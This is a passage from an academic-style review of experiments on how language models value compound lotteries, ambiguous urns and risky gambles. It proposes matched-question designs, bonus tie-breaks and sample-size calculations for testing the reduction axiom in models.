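The closest thing to a staging test on recent models uses the St. Petersburg game. The prize starts at $2, and the game's expected value is infinite with no limit on the number of tosses. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and most answered with their reasoning modes off. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models named a finite price, and the median was $10.

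Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21. Heads on each possible toss contributes $1, and the last dollar presumably comes from a prize for 20 tails in a row. This time 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value.

A model that bids $21 prices the compound lottery as an expected-value maximiser would, whether it combined the 20 stages correctly or had memorised the answer. Its compound-risk premium is zero if it would also pay $21 for a single draw with the same prizes and odds. Huang and colleagues didn't offer such a draw, so we don't know whether it would. Adding Kaivanto and Kroll's urn would have helped to test this.

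The bids are also inconsistent in a way that matters for designing a test. The original game pays more than the shortened one if the first 20 tosses are all tails, and the same otherwise, so no model should bid more for the shortened game. But the median bid of $10 for the original means that at least 13 models bid $10 or less for it, and all but two of the 28 bid the expected value of the shortened game. At least 11 models must therefore have bid more for the shortened game than for the original.

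These models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and given a modest sum when it wasn't. A test of reduction could accidentally produce a similar result if only the one-stage form lists its probabilities, because a model might calculate the value of that form and guess the value of the two-stage one. The difference would look like a compound-risk premium even if the model were indifferent to the number of stages.

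In another variant, models had $10,000 and could play the original game 100 times for a fixed fee per play. At a temperature of 0.7, 13 of the 28 models bid $100 per play, which commits the whole sum. This variant adds more plays instead of splitting one gamble into stages, so it changes the final odds and does not test reduction.

### Writing matched questions

A direct test needs pairs of gambles that differ only in their stages. Suppose a model has to choose between tenders for a food importer bidding for a $52,000 contract.

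- **Two stages:** the bid has a 60% chance of reaching the shortlist, and a shortlisted bid has a 45% chance of winning.
- **One stage:** the bid has a 27% chance of winning.
- **Control:** every bid reaches the shortlist, and a shortlisted bid has a 27% chance of winning.

The control mentions a shortlist but involves only one risk. If a model values it differently from the one-stage version, the story is affecting its answers. A control like this would have helped interpret GPT-3's answers, because the two-stage question it was given was also the only one of the three to mention a game.

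The prompts should say that every result arrives on the same day, so that a preference for early news can't influence the choice. The stakes should be in the thousands of dollars, because Fish and colleagues found that models often maximised expected value when only $10 was at stake.

A good set of questions also needs gambles with second chances. For example, a bidder might have a 40% chance of winning a first tender and, after losing it, a 30% chance of winning a second. The overall chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Some agents, such as the one that squares probabilities, violate reduction only in gambles of this kind. We should analyse these gambles separately from the shortlist ones, because the Prelec agent's premiums for the two have opposite signs and could cancel out.

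New wording makes memorised answers less useful. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, studied the risky choices of 20 models using gambles similar but not identical to the classic ones. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) used wholly original scenarios with three options instead of the usual two, then gave models the same decisions in purely mathematical form, without the story. Testing reduction with and without a story would show whether a model's preference depends on the story.

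Each question should also have its own session. A model that has just valued one form of a lottery may repeat that value for the other form, as some of Abdellaoui and colleagues' students may have done. One-question sessions are expensive with people, and Harrison and colleagues got at most seven answers from them for any direct pair. With a model, we can run thousands of separate sessions, and no earlier question can influence the answer.

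### Checking the arithmetic

If a model undervalues the importer's two-stage bid, it may have multiplied wrongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) sets a useful precedent by requiring models to pass a competence test before it used their choices to estimate their preferences. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, a model playing the proposer had to show that it could calculate its own earnings if the other player accepted.

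The equivalent for reduction is to ask the model for the importer's overall chance of winning, which is 27%. This question also needs a separate session, because a model that has just calculated the figure may use it in a choice when it otherwise wouldn't.

Current models should rarely get 0.60 × 0.45 wrong, but they can still make mistakes about combined events. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes judged two events together to be likelier than one of them alone, which is impossible, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 1. The questions asked for judgements of likelihood, so the results don't show that GPT-5 would fail at multiplying stated probabilities. They do suggest that a model can follow one rule of probability and still break another.

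A model can also pass the arithmetic check and still fail to reduce a two-stage gamble when choosing. *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries* reports this failure in human subjects, who favoured some equivalent lotteries over others even when the experiment controlled for limits on calculation. To further separate this failure from an inability to calculate, half of the two-stage prompts could state the overall 27% next to the stages. If a model's preference for the one-stage bid disappears in those prompts, it probably could multiply the probabilities but didn't do so when choosing.

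### Telling a preference from a tie-break

A model that satisfies reduction is indifferent between the importer's two bids, so its answer may depend on something trivial, most obviously the order of the options. One model in *Sparks of Rationality* looked neutral between an urn with known contents and one with unknown contents only because its choices followed the order in which the urns appeared.

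Reversing the order in half the sessions controls for order effects, but not for biases toward one form. For instance, an indifferent model might always pick the shorter description, which will usually be the one-stage bid. It would then choose the one-stage bid every time, even though it wouldn't give up a cent for it.

We can test whether a model is indifferent between the two forms by adding a small bonus to one of the bids. Suppose one bid pays an extra $100 whether it wins or loses, about 0.7% of its expected value of $14,040. An indifferent model should now choose whichever bid has the bonus.

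| Model | Bonus on the two-stage bid | No bonus | Bonus on the one-stage bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no habit | Two-stage | Either | One-stage |
| Indifferent, but favours one stage in a tie | Two-stage | One-stage | One-stage |
| Would give up more than $100 for one stage | One-stage | One-stage | One-stage |
| Follows option order | First listed | First listed | First listed |

Without a bonus, the second and third models look identical, even though only the third violates reduction. Raising the bonus in steps until the third model switches also gives an estimate of its compound-risk premium. If it turns down $400 but accepts $800, the premium is between those amounts, at least if the model values money at face value.

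The method has two weaknesses. In a model with strong order effects, a $100 bonus may affect the choice less than which option is listed first, so every bonus question needs to be asked in both orders too. The bonus may also make the question look like a puzzle about finding the better deal, which could prompt a model to calculate when it otherwise wouldn't. Comparing small and large bonuses won't fix this, but stated prices can provide a check because they involve no bonus.

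A test can also let the model answer "indifferent", as *Sparks of Rationality* does. This option is worth including, but a model may say it is indifferent and still turn down $100 to get the one-stage bid.

### Measuring both choices and prices

A model's selling prices for gambles can be inconsistent with its choices between them. In an experiment with 25,920 calls, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between pairs of gambles, one offering a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large prize. In separate sessions, they named a selling price for each gamble. The models often chose the gamble with the likelier prize but set a higher price on the other, a pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people in the 1970s.

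Let c be the share of sessions in which a model chooses the likelier prize, and v the probability that it prices that gamble higher. If we pair its choices and prices at random, they disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

For example, a model with c = 0.8 and v = 0.35 has an inconsistency rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The four models averaged 48.4% at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest.

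This rate would be misleading in a test of reduction. A model that is indifferent between two forms might choose each half the time and price each higher half the time. Its c and v would both be 0.5, which gives an inconsistency rate of 50% even though indifference is not inconsistent. The difference between c and v is more informative because it is the smallest disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce, and it is zero for the indifferent model. It averaged 34.2% across the four models at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so randomness can't explain most of their inconsistency.

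One possible explanation is that models focus on probabilities when choosing and on prizes when pricing. If so, a model choosing between the importer's bids might prefer the two-stage one because 60% and 45% look better than 27%. It might still price the bids equally, because both offer $52,000. Measuring only prices would miss this violation, while measuring only choices would miss a model that chooses each bid equally often but asks a lower price for the two-stage one.

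A price list falls between the two methods. The model chooses between the gamble and a sure amount that varies from one session to the next. The amount at which the model switches is its certainty equivalent. Chambers and Echenique point out that experimenters already use such lists to find points of indifference. With one list for the compound form and one for the reduced form, we could calculate a compound-risk premium from choices alone and compare it with the one from stated prices.

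The test should also include questions in which one option is plainly better, such as the same two-stage bid for a larger contract, to catch the basic inconsistencies that Dembo and colleagues warn about. The four models rarely gave inconsistent answers to such questions, which suggests that their other inconsistencies don't come from a general inability to compare gambles.

### How many answers are enough

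Suppose a model chooses the two-stage bid 60% of the time when there is no bonus, and we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent answers we need is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

But 194 answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how the model treats stages, because they all depend on the same wording. If we collect m answers for each wording, and the answers within a wording have a correlation of ρ, we need to multiply n by

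1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ = 0.3, which is a guess until someone runs a pilot. With ten answers per wording, the multiplier is 3.7, and the test needs about 720 answers to 72 wordings. With two answers per wording, one for each option order, the multiplier is 1.3, and 254 answers to 127 wordings are enough. Writing new scenarios is therefore a better use of effort than repeating old ones, especially at a temperature of zero, where repeating a prompt adds almost no information.

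This is also the main statistical problem with the GPT-3 result. With a correlation of 0.3, answers to a single wording give no more information than about three independent answers (1 / 0.3), however many we collect.

Showing that a model reduces compound lotteries is harder than showing that it doesn't. If 194 independent answers split evenly, the true share could still be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. The bonus questions give a tighter limit, because a model that reliably takes the extra $100, whichever bid it comes with, can't have a compound-risk premium much larger than $100 in either direction on that gamble.

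## How language models choose when probabilities are unknown

Researchers have given several language models a version of Ellsberg's choice between an urn with known contents and one with unknown contents. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. If ambiguity aversion comes from a failure to reduce compound lotteries, as Halevy argued from his results with people, these choices are indirect evidence that the models fail to reduce them. But the evidence is weak, because a model that is indifferent between the two bets could also pick the known urn out of habit.

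### Small models and a 50-ball urn

In *Sparks of Rationality*, models chose between two urns, each holding 50 red and black balls. One urn held 25 of each color, and the other held an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won a prize ($30 in the printed example). The prize and the wording varied, and the urns appeared in random order.

The models were small and available for anyone to download: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo 3 7B. Most chose the urn with known probabilities nearly every time, far more often than people usually do. The exception was the version of Olmo that answers without a thinking phase, whose choices largely followed the order of the options.

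These results look odd next to the same study's findings on gambles with stated odds. With its thinking phase on, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount, and its fitted probability weights were close to the stated probabilities. An expected-value maximiser that considers red and black equally likely values a $30 bet on either urn at $15, so it has no reason to favour the urn whose contents are known.

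The explanation may be that an indifferent model has no reason to avoid the known urn either. The printed prompt didn't let a model answer "indifferent", so an indifferent model had to pick an urn. The study also turned off random sampling, so a share near 100% shows which way a model leans, but not how strongly.

The bet also paid only on red. If a model guesses that the unknown urn is 45% red, a bet that pays $30 on that urn is worth $13.50, and an expected-value maximiser will choose the known urn without being ambiguity averse. To show ambiguity aversion, a model would have to prefer the known urn for bets on black as well.

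### Larger models and both colours

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions, first for a bet that paid $20 on red and then for a bet that paid $20 on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, and they chose the 50–50 urn for both colours every time.

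People usually pick the known urn both times, and Bini and colleagues classify this pattern as irrational. But it violates expected utility theory only if the model strictly prefers the known urn for at least one of the colours. A model that assigns the colours equal probability is indifferent between the urns both times, so it can pick the known urn twice without violating the theory.

The prompt also listed the known urn first in both questions and gave no option to say that the bets were equally good. A model that always picks the first option would have produced the same 100 answers. This is plausible, since many of the models in Buchanan and Foster's test kept choosing the same label when the two options were identical.

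The Ellsberg question was one of 16 that Bini and colleagues put to twelve models. Six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. The other ten were about beliefs. One asked whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. (The small one does, because small samples vary more.) The large models tended to give human-like answers about preferences and correct answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly correct answers to all ten belief questions.

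The table shows how the share of each kind of answer differed between groups of models, in percentage points, after controlling for model family. All the differences are statistically significant except the +22.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models versus older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
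| Large models versus smaller ones of the same generation | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

These figures pool all the questions of each type, so they don't show whether ambiguity aversion itself increases with model size or generation. There are only six preference questions, so one or two could account for much of the pattern.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve its beliefs. If they are right, and the pattern extends to two-stage gambles, a larger model might calculate the reduced probability more accurately but be no more likely to choose as if the two forms were equivalent.

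However, the trend may not have lasted. The twelve models came out between 2022 and 2024, the four largest in 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models in later studies often maximise expected value, at least for small stakes. Neither urn test included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer tests may well exist, since Ellsberg's question takes only a few lines to ask.

### Telling a model to be rational

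Bini and colleagues also told the models at the start of the prompt to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preference questions and 3.3 points for belief questions, though the latter increase was only marginally significant. Telling the models to think like ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

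Bini and colleagues also tested more detailed instructions on three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the one-sentence instruction produced no significant improvement. When they replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, the share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with the one-sentence instruction alone.

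A model that followed such an instruction perfectly would be indifferent between the urns in the Ellsberg question, so it could still choose either one. If the instruction doesn't change a model's choice of urn, we therefore learn little about whether the model followed it.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, offers a way to measure how reliably a model chooses the better of several unequal bets, even when nobody has stated all the odds. The standard is subjective expected utility theory, in which an agent supplies its own probabilities and then maximises expected utility. If gamble r has expected utility EU(r), Helzner assumes that the model picks it from a menu with probability

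P(r) = exp(α · EU(r)) / Σₛ exp(α · EU(s))

where the sum covers every gamble on the menu. The number α is the model's sensitivity. A model with an α of zero picks at random, and one with a very large α almost always picks the best gamble. If two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.02, a model with an α of 52 picks the better one 74% of the time, and a model with an α of 110 does so 90% of the time.

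Helzner estimates α together with the model's probabilities and utilities. The model first writes a short assessment of each gamble. Separate software converts the text into 32 numbers, which Helzner uses to infer the probabilities the model attaches to each prize. In simulations, the method recovered α fairly precisely but gave much less information about the probabilities and utilities.

In the urn study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from menus of two to four gambles, with prizes from $0 to $3. Of the 30 gambles, eight gave the count for every colour, twelve gave limits such as "at least 15 are black", and ten gave the count for only one colour. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

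GPT-4o's median sensitivity fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. Claude's varied between 53 and 85 with no clear trend. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), a report on the GPT-4o half of the urn study, concludes that the model matters more than the task, because GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell with temperature in a study of insurance claims, while Claude's showed no clear fall.

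The urn data alone are weak support for that conclusion. Claude's temperature could not be set above 1, and more than half of GPT-4o's decline in sensitivity occurred above 1. There is a 79% probability that GPT-4o was less sensitive at a temperature of 1 than at 0, and a 77% probability that Claude's sensitivity trended downward over the same range. Helzner's later paper more cautiously calls the difference between the models suggestive. The earlier report also gives two figures for GPT-4o's slope, −38 and −48 per unit of temperature. The second seems to come from mismatched denominators in the code, which inflate it by a quarter (38.4 × 1.25 = 48).

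As Helzner (2026) states in *From Insurance to Urns*, none of this measures ambiguity aversion. An urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions shows why. If a model prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and also to a bet on yellow, then no single set of probabilities fits both preferences, as with Ellsberg's two urns, because black and yellow can't both be rarer than red.

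But Helzner's method can infer different probabilities for each gamble. It could give black a 25% chance in one gamble and yellow a 25% chance in another, then describe the model as a pessimist that very reliably maximises expected utility. An ambiguity-averse model could therefore have a high α. Helzner also analysed all 30 gambles together, so we can't compare choices made when the odds were stated to those made when they weren't.

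### Odds given in words

People often describe odds in words such as "likely", which give only a rough idea of the probability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested how seven models respond to 14 such expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

Wang and colleagues first matched each verbal expression of probability, such as "likely", to a number. A model chose repeatedly between a "likely" chance of a prize and a numerical chance of the same prize, such as 60% or 80%. If it chose each option half the time when the numerical chance was 75%, its match for "likely" was 75%. The researchers then took 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier experiment with people, replaced the probabilities with the closest-matching expressions, and sampled each choice 256 times.

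The models ranked the expressions in a similar order, and most of their matches were broadly in line with human judgements. But their choices changed when words replaced numbers. Most models' fitted attitude to risk stayed fairly stable, while their probability weighting and the extra weight they gave to losses shifted more. Larger models tended to shift less than smaller ones.

Some of the shifts may be weak evidence about the models' preferences. Even with numerical odds, prospect theory fitted the choices of two of the seven models too poorly for its parameter estimates to be reliable. Wang and colleagues also turned reasoning off in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so the results don't show how these models would choose if they were free to calculate.

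A model whose choices shift when a probability is given in words instead of numbers doesn't violate the reduction axiom either. A "likely" prize is a compound lottery only if the model has a second-order belief about what "likely" means. For example, it might consider chances of 70% and 90% equally plausible, which reduces to 80%. The matching procedure doesn't reveal this belief. If the model matches the word with 72%, it may dislike vague odds, or it may take "likely" to mean 72%.

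Comparing opposite expressions could help separate these explanations. Suppose a model matches "highly likely" with 64% and "somewhat unlikely" with 26%. If the two expressions describe an event and its opposite, the matches should total 100%, and the missing 10 points could reflect a dislike of vague odds. Wang and colleagues rescale each pair to total 100%, which would give 71% and 29% here. Rescaling makes sense for building lotteries, but it removes the gap that a test of ambiguity aversion would need.

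### Does avoiding the unknown urn show failed reduction?

When a model chooses the known urn, we can infer that it failed to reduce a compound lottery only if three conditions hold. The model must really prefer that urn. Its second-order belief about the other urn, meaning how likely it thinks each possible mix of colours is, must not make the colour it is betting on less likely to be drawn than from the known urn. And it must avoid the other urn because of how it combines that belief with the chances of the draw. The urn tests don't establish any of these conditions.

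I think a tendency to break ties in favour of the known urn is the most likely explanation of the results in *Sparks of Rationality*, at least for the model that otherwise tracked expected value. It would also explain why the models' choices were so much more uniform than people's, since a model without random sampling tends to repeat its choice, while a person who is indifferent may pick either urn.

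The models may also have been repeating a textbook answer. Ellsberg's problem is famous, and Bini and colleagues' prompt is close to the classic wording. The effect of the prospect theory summary shows that describing human biases to a model can make its answers more human-like, even when the prompt includes an instruction to avoid those biases.

A model that imitates what it has read could choose the known urn in Ellsberg's question and still get the belief questions right, as the large models mostly did. Many of the belief questions are famous too, but textbooks usually present the common answers to them as errors. The common answer to Ellsberg's question has serious defenders, including Ellsberg himself, who argued that it was a reasonable response to poorly specified odds.

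Another possibility is that a model might act as if whoever filled the unknown urn wanted the bet to lose. *Sparks of Rationality* can't rule this out because the bet paid only on red. Asking about both colours should help, since one urn can't be short of both. But Bini and colleagues told the models to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. A model could take this to mean that someone fills a new urn for each bet, and then act as if the first urn were short of red balls and the second short of black.

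Helzner describes another interpretation of the human pattern, from the philosopher Isaac Levi. On this view, a person facing the unknown urn may have no settled ranking of the two bets, so the choice doesn't reveal a preference. The same could easily be true of a model.

Some models may really dislike unknown odds. Sadness tends to make people less ambiguity averse, and *Sparks of Rationality* found a similar effect when it altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a direction associated with sadness. The model chose the urn with known odds less often, especially when the prize was large. But when a prompt told the model to act sad, it chose that urn slightly more often. Neither result shows a real dislike of unknown odds, because a weak habit of breaking ties might be just as easy to shift.

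Even a real aversion to unknown odds wouldn't show that a language model fails to reduce compound lotteries. Under both the smooth ambiguity model and maxmin expected utility, an agent can avoid the urn with unknown odds and still reduce lotteries with known odds, as some of the actuaries did.

Asking a model to explain its choice isn't a reliable way to learn how it chose. In one published example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, it concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, but it then chose the $30.

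A better test would vary the prizes. The table shows how much the other bet must pay before each of four agents switches to it from the known urn, which pays $30. In the second column of prizes, a coin flip picks the winning colour after someone has filled the unknown urn. The chance of winning is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 50% for any share p of red balls. In the last column, the agent is told that a coin flip decides whether the urn is 80% or 20% red. The bottom two agents believe the unknown urn is equally likely to be 80% or 20% red.

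| Agent | Unknown urn, bet on red | Unknown urn, coin picks the colour | Coin decides whether the urn is 80% or 20% red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value, picks the known urn in a tie | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Maximises expected value, suspects the urn is 40% red | $37.50 | $30 | $30 |
| Smooth model, φ the square root | $33.33 | $30 | $30 |
| Works backward, squares probabilities | $39.47 | $39.47 | $39.47 |

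The first agent switches as soon as the other bet pays a cent more, so its choice at equal prizes was only a tie-break. The next two need a better prize in the first column but not for compound lotteries. Only the backward agent needs a better prize when it knows the odds of both stages, which violates reduction. The results in *Sparks of Rationality* and Bini and colleagues' results are compatible with all four rows, because their known and unknown urns always paid the same prize.

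Neither study offered its models a compound lottery alongside its reduced form, and no known study measures both attitudes in the same model. Such a study would need new wording as well as unequal prizes, because a model repeating a textbook answer might refuse the unknown urn with a $40 prize when the prompt mentions red and black balls, yet accept the same odds for a $31 prize in a question about shipping contracts.

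## Why a model might reduce in one setting and not in another

A model might value a two-stage gamble and its reduced form equally because it calculates what each is worth. It might instead repeat people's answers from its training text, or react to surface features such as the word "guaranteed". These explanations predict different choices in Kahneman and Tversky's game, where a player has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000.

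- A model that calculates expected values takes the riskier option in both the two-stage game and its reduced form, because 800 is more than 750.
- A model that repeats human answers takes the sure money in the two-stage game and leans towards the riskier option in the reduced form.
- A model that reacts to "guaranteed" takes the 3,000 whenever the question attaches that word to it, and otherwise has no clear preference.

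GPT-3 fits none of these, since it switched in the opposite direction from people. The evidence on newer models comes almost entirely from one-stage gambles, so any conclusions about reduction are inferences.

### Models that calculate

Ge and colleagues compared their 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an expected-value maximiser. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open, and six were intermediate versions saved during training. They all faced the same three pairs of gambles:

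- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

The expected values in the first pair, 33 and 32.64, are hard to tell apart without calculating. Always choosing the larger prize fails in the third pair, and always choosing the likelier one fails in the first two.

The researchers also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a brief mathematical justification. In some versions, they replaced the probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

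The models fell into two groups. The choices of the commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the expected-value maximiser. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither group chose much like people, whose choices correlated at only 0.14 with the maximiser's. That correlation is low partly because people tend to depart from expected value on gambles of this kind.

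Order, framing as a gain or loss, and requests for an explanation barely affected the commercial reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. People were less sensitive to order and framing than the conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them partway back.

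Ge and colleagues attribute the split between conversational and reasoning models to training in mathematical reasoning. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the maths version behaved like a reasoning model. Two other pairs of open models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, showed the same difference.

The Olmo pair complicates this explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the conversational version started from a checkpoint that had already been through the first round of reasoning training. It had therefore learned to reason like the other version, and later training changed how it chose. Working through a problem before answering may matter as much as having learned how to do so.

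Reasoning models like GPT-5.1 should reduce compound lotteries, at least when the probabilities are stated, because an expected-value maximiser satisfies the reduction axiom whether it works forward or backward. No direct test of this prediction seems to exist. It is less secure when a model has to infer the odds from past results. When given lists of payoffs, the commercial reasoning models moved moderately away from expected value, and most of the open ones moved a lot.

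*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) found a similar trend across generations of OpenAI models. The models chose between various sure amounts and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10 tokens. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. An expected-value maximiser would also score 9.49 in this test if it took the sure amount in a tie. Older models came closer to expected value when they reasoned before answering or saw all the sure amounts at once. Both conditions make calculation easier, so the paper suggests that newer models give steadier answers because they calculate more often.

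But the newer models didn't calculate in every setting. When the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8% less than expected value. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 accepted about 15% less at $10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 24% less.

Whether this caution interferes with reduction depends on its source. A model whose utility curve flattens out for large sums can still value a two-stage gamble and its single-stage form equally. But if the model marks down anything risky by 15% at each stage, it will value a two-stage gamble at 0.85², or 72%, of its expected value and the equivalent single draw at 85%.

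Steady answers don't prove that a model is calculating, either. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. The models' choices there were far from expected value but hardly changed with the wording, perhaps because the models had adopted a rule of never risking that outcome. Following a rule can also lead a model to violate reduction. For example, a model that refuses any draw with less than even odds would enter a 60% draw followed by another 60% draw, yet turn down a single 36% draw for the same prize.

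A model that calculates expected values also needs a way to break ties. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* forced GPT-4o and o3 to choose among three options with equal expected values, and both models took the risk-free option every time. Choosing the less risky option can't break a tie between a compound lottery and its reduced form, because they are equally risky. But a model might apply this rule to the second stage alone and treat a 25% chance of a "sure" 3,000 as the safe choice.

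### Models that copy people

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B adopt preferences they read about. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one, and told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in either currency at even odds.

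In 37.5% of runs, a model took a sure 10 units in the popular currency but not in the other one. The share fell to 17% when the sure amount was 5 units, which meant giving up half the expected value. Copying was therefore less common when it meant sacrificing expected value, but it still occurred.

In another version, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, so it isn't evidence of which currency people like. The models still copied the supposed preference for Tenits about as strongly as before.

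The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, to about the same extent whether the experiment they read about had 10,583 participants or 43. With no abstract to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. The figure was 1.79 after it read an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after it read one reporting almost none. The prompt told the model to use only the information provided, which weakens this comparison as evidence of spontaneous copying.

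In all four studies, the prompt included the human behaviour, so the results don't show how much a model copies from its training data. They do suggest that copying could matter for reduction. A model that calculates would value a compound lottery and its reduced form equally, so it could copy a human preference for one without choosing a worse option. The same model could calculate when one option is clearly better and imitate people when neither is.

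In a follow-up test consistent with this idea, GPT-4o answered for all the loss-aversion lotteries at once, and the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal.

If a model copies human behaviour, its choices are clearly predictable only where that behaviour is well known and consistent. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people prefer compound lotteries or their reduced forms, so a model that had learned from all this research might have no consistent preference.

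### Sound probabilities and swayed choices

Something irrelevant can also affect a model's choices even when it estimates probabilities well. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. A good stock paid $10 with probability 75% and lost $10 otherwise, while a bad stock had the opposite odds. Zheng didn't tell the models which kind of stock they had, but showed them its result after each round.

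This stock is a compound lottery. If q is the probability that the stock is good, its reduced chance of paying $10 is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

The stock's expected value is 10q − 5 dollars. When q is 80%, the reduced chance of winning is 65% and the stock is worth $3, the same as the bond, so an expected-value maximiser should buy the stock only if q is above 80%.

Before each choice, the model described what an unrelated image brought to mind. Positive images made it 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock than negative ones did. The images hardly changed its estimates of q, which stayed close to the correct values. The effect on choices persisted when the model was instructed to base its choice on its latest estimate, but it was smaller for the GPT-5 models.

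Beliefs and choices are less separate than this suggests. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image shifted that estimate too, so images may affect whichever answer comes next.

Even so, the result matters for tests of reduction because printing the overall odds next to a two-stage gamble may not be enough to make a model choose by them. The experiment doesn't show a failure to reduce, because Zheng never offered a one-stage stock with the same odds. The images might have affected that choice just as much.

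Other surface features have less effect on some recent models. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their token gamble in dozens of ways, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". With the most extreme fifth of the rewordings excluded, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't change at all, while Claude Opus 5's varied by almost a full token. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent also changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or separately.

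### Lotteries without the risk

Some apparent attitudes to risk may come from difficulty working out what a gamble is worth. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in people using riskless versions of lotteries, which he called mirrors. Suppose 90 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the other ten are empty. The lottery pays a player the contents of one random box, while the mirror pays the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain.

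A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value. But Oprea's participants priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. They tended to overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and did the reverse for losses. Oprea concluded that complexity causes this pattern. His critics think participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They told some simulated participants that they were "very bad at math", others that they were average, and others that they were mathematical geniuses, and gave a fourth group no description. The probabilities ran from 5% to 95%.

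Lottery and mirror prices generally either both showed the human pattern or both stayed near expected value, and the pattern never appeared only for lotteries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku departed most from expected value. The three stronger models mostly gave the expected value unless the prompt said they were very bad at maths, in which case they showed the human pattern most clearly.

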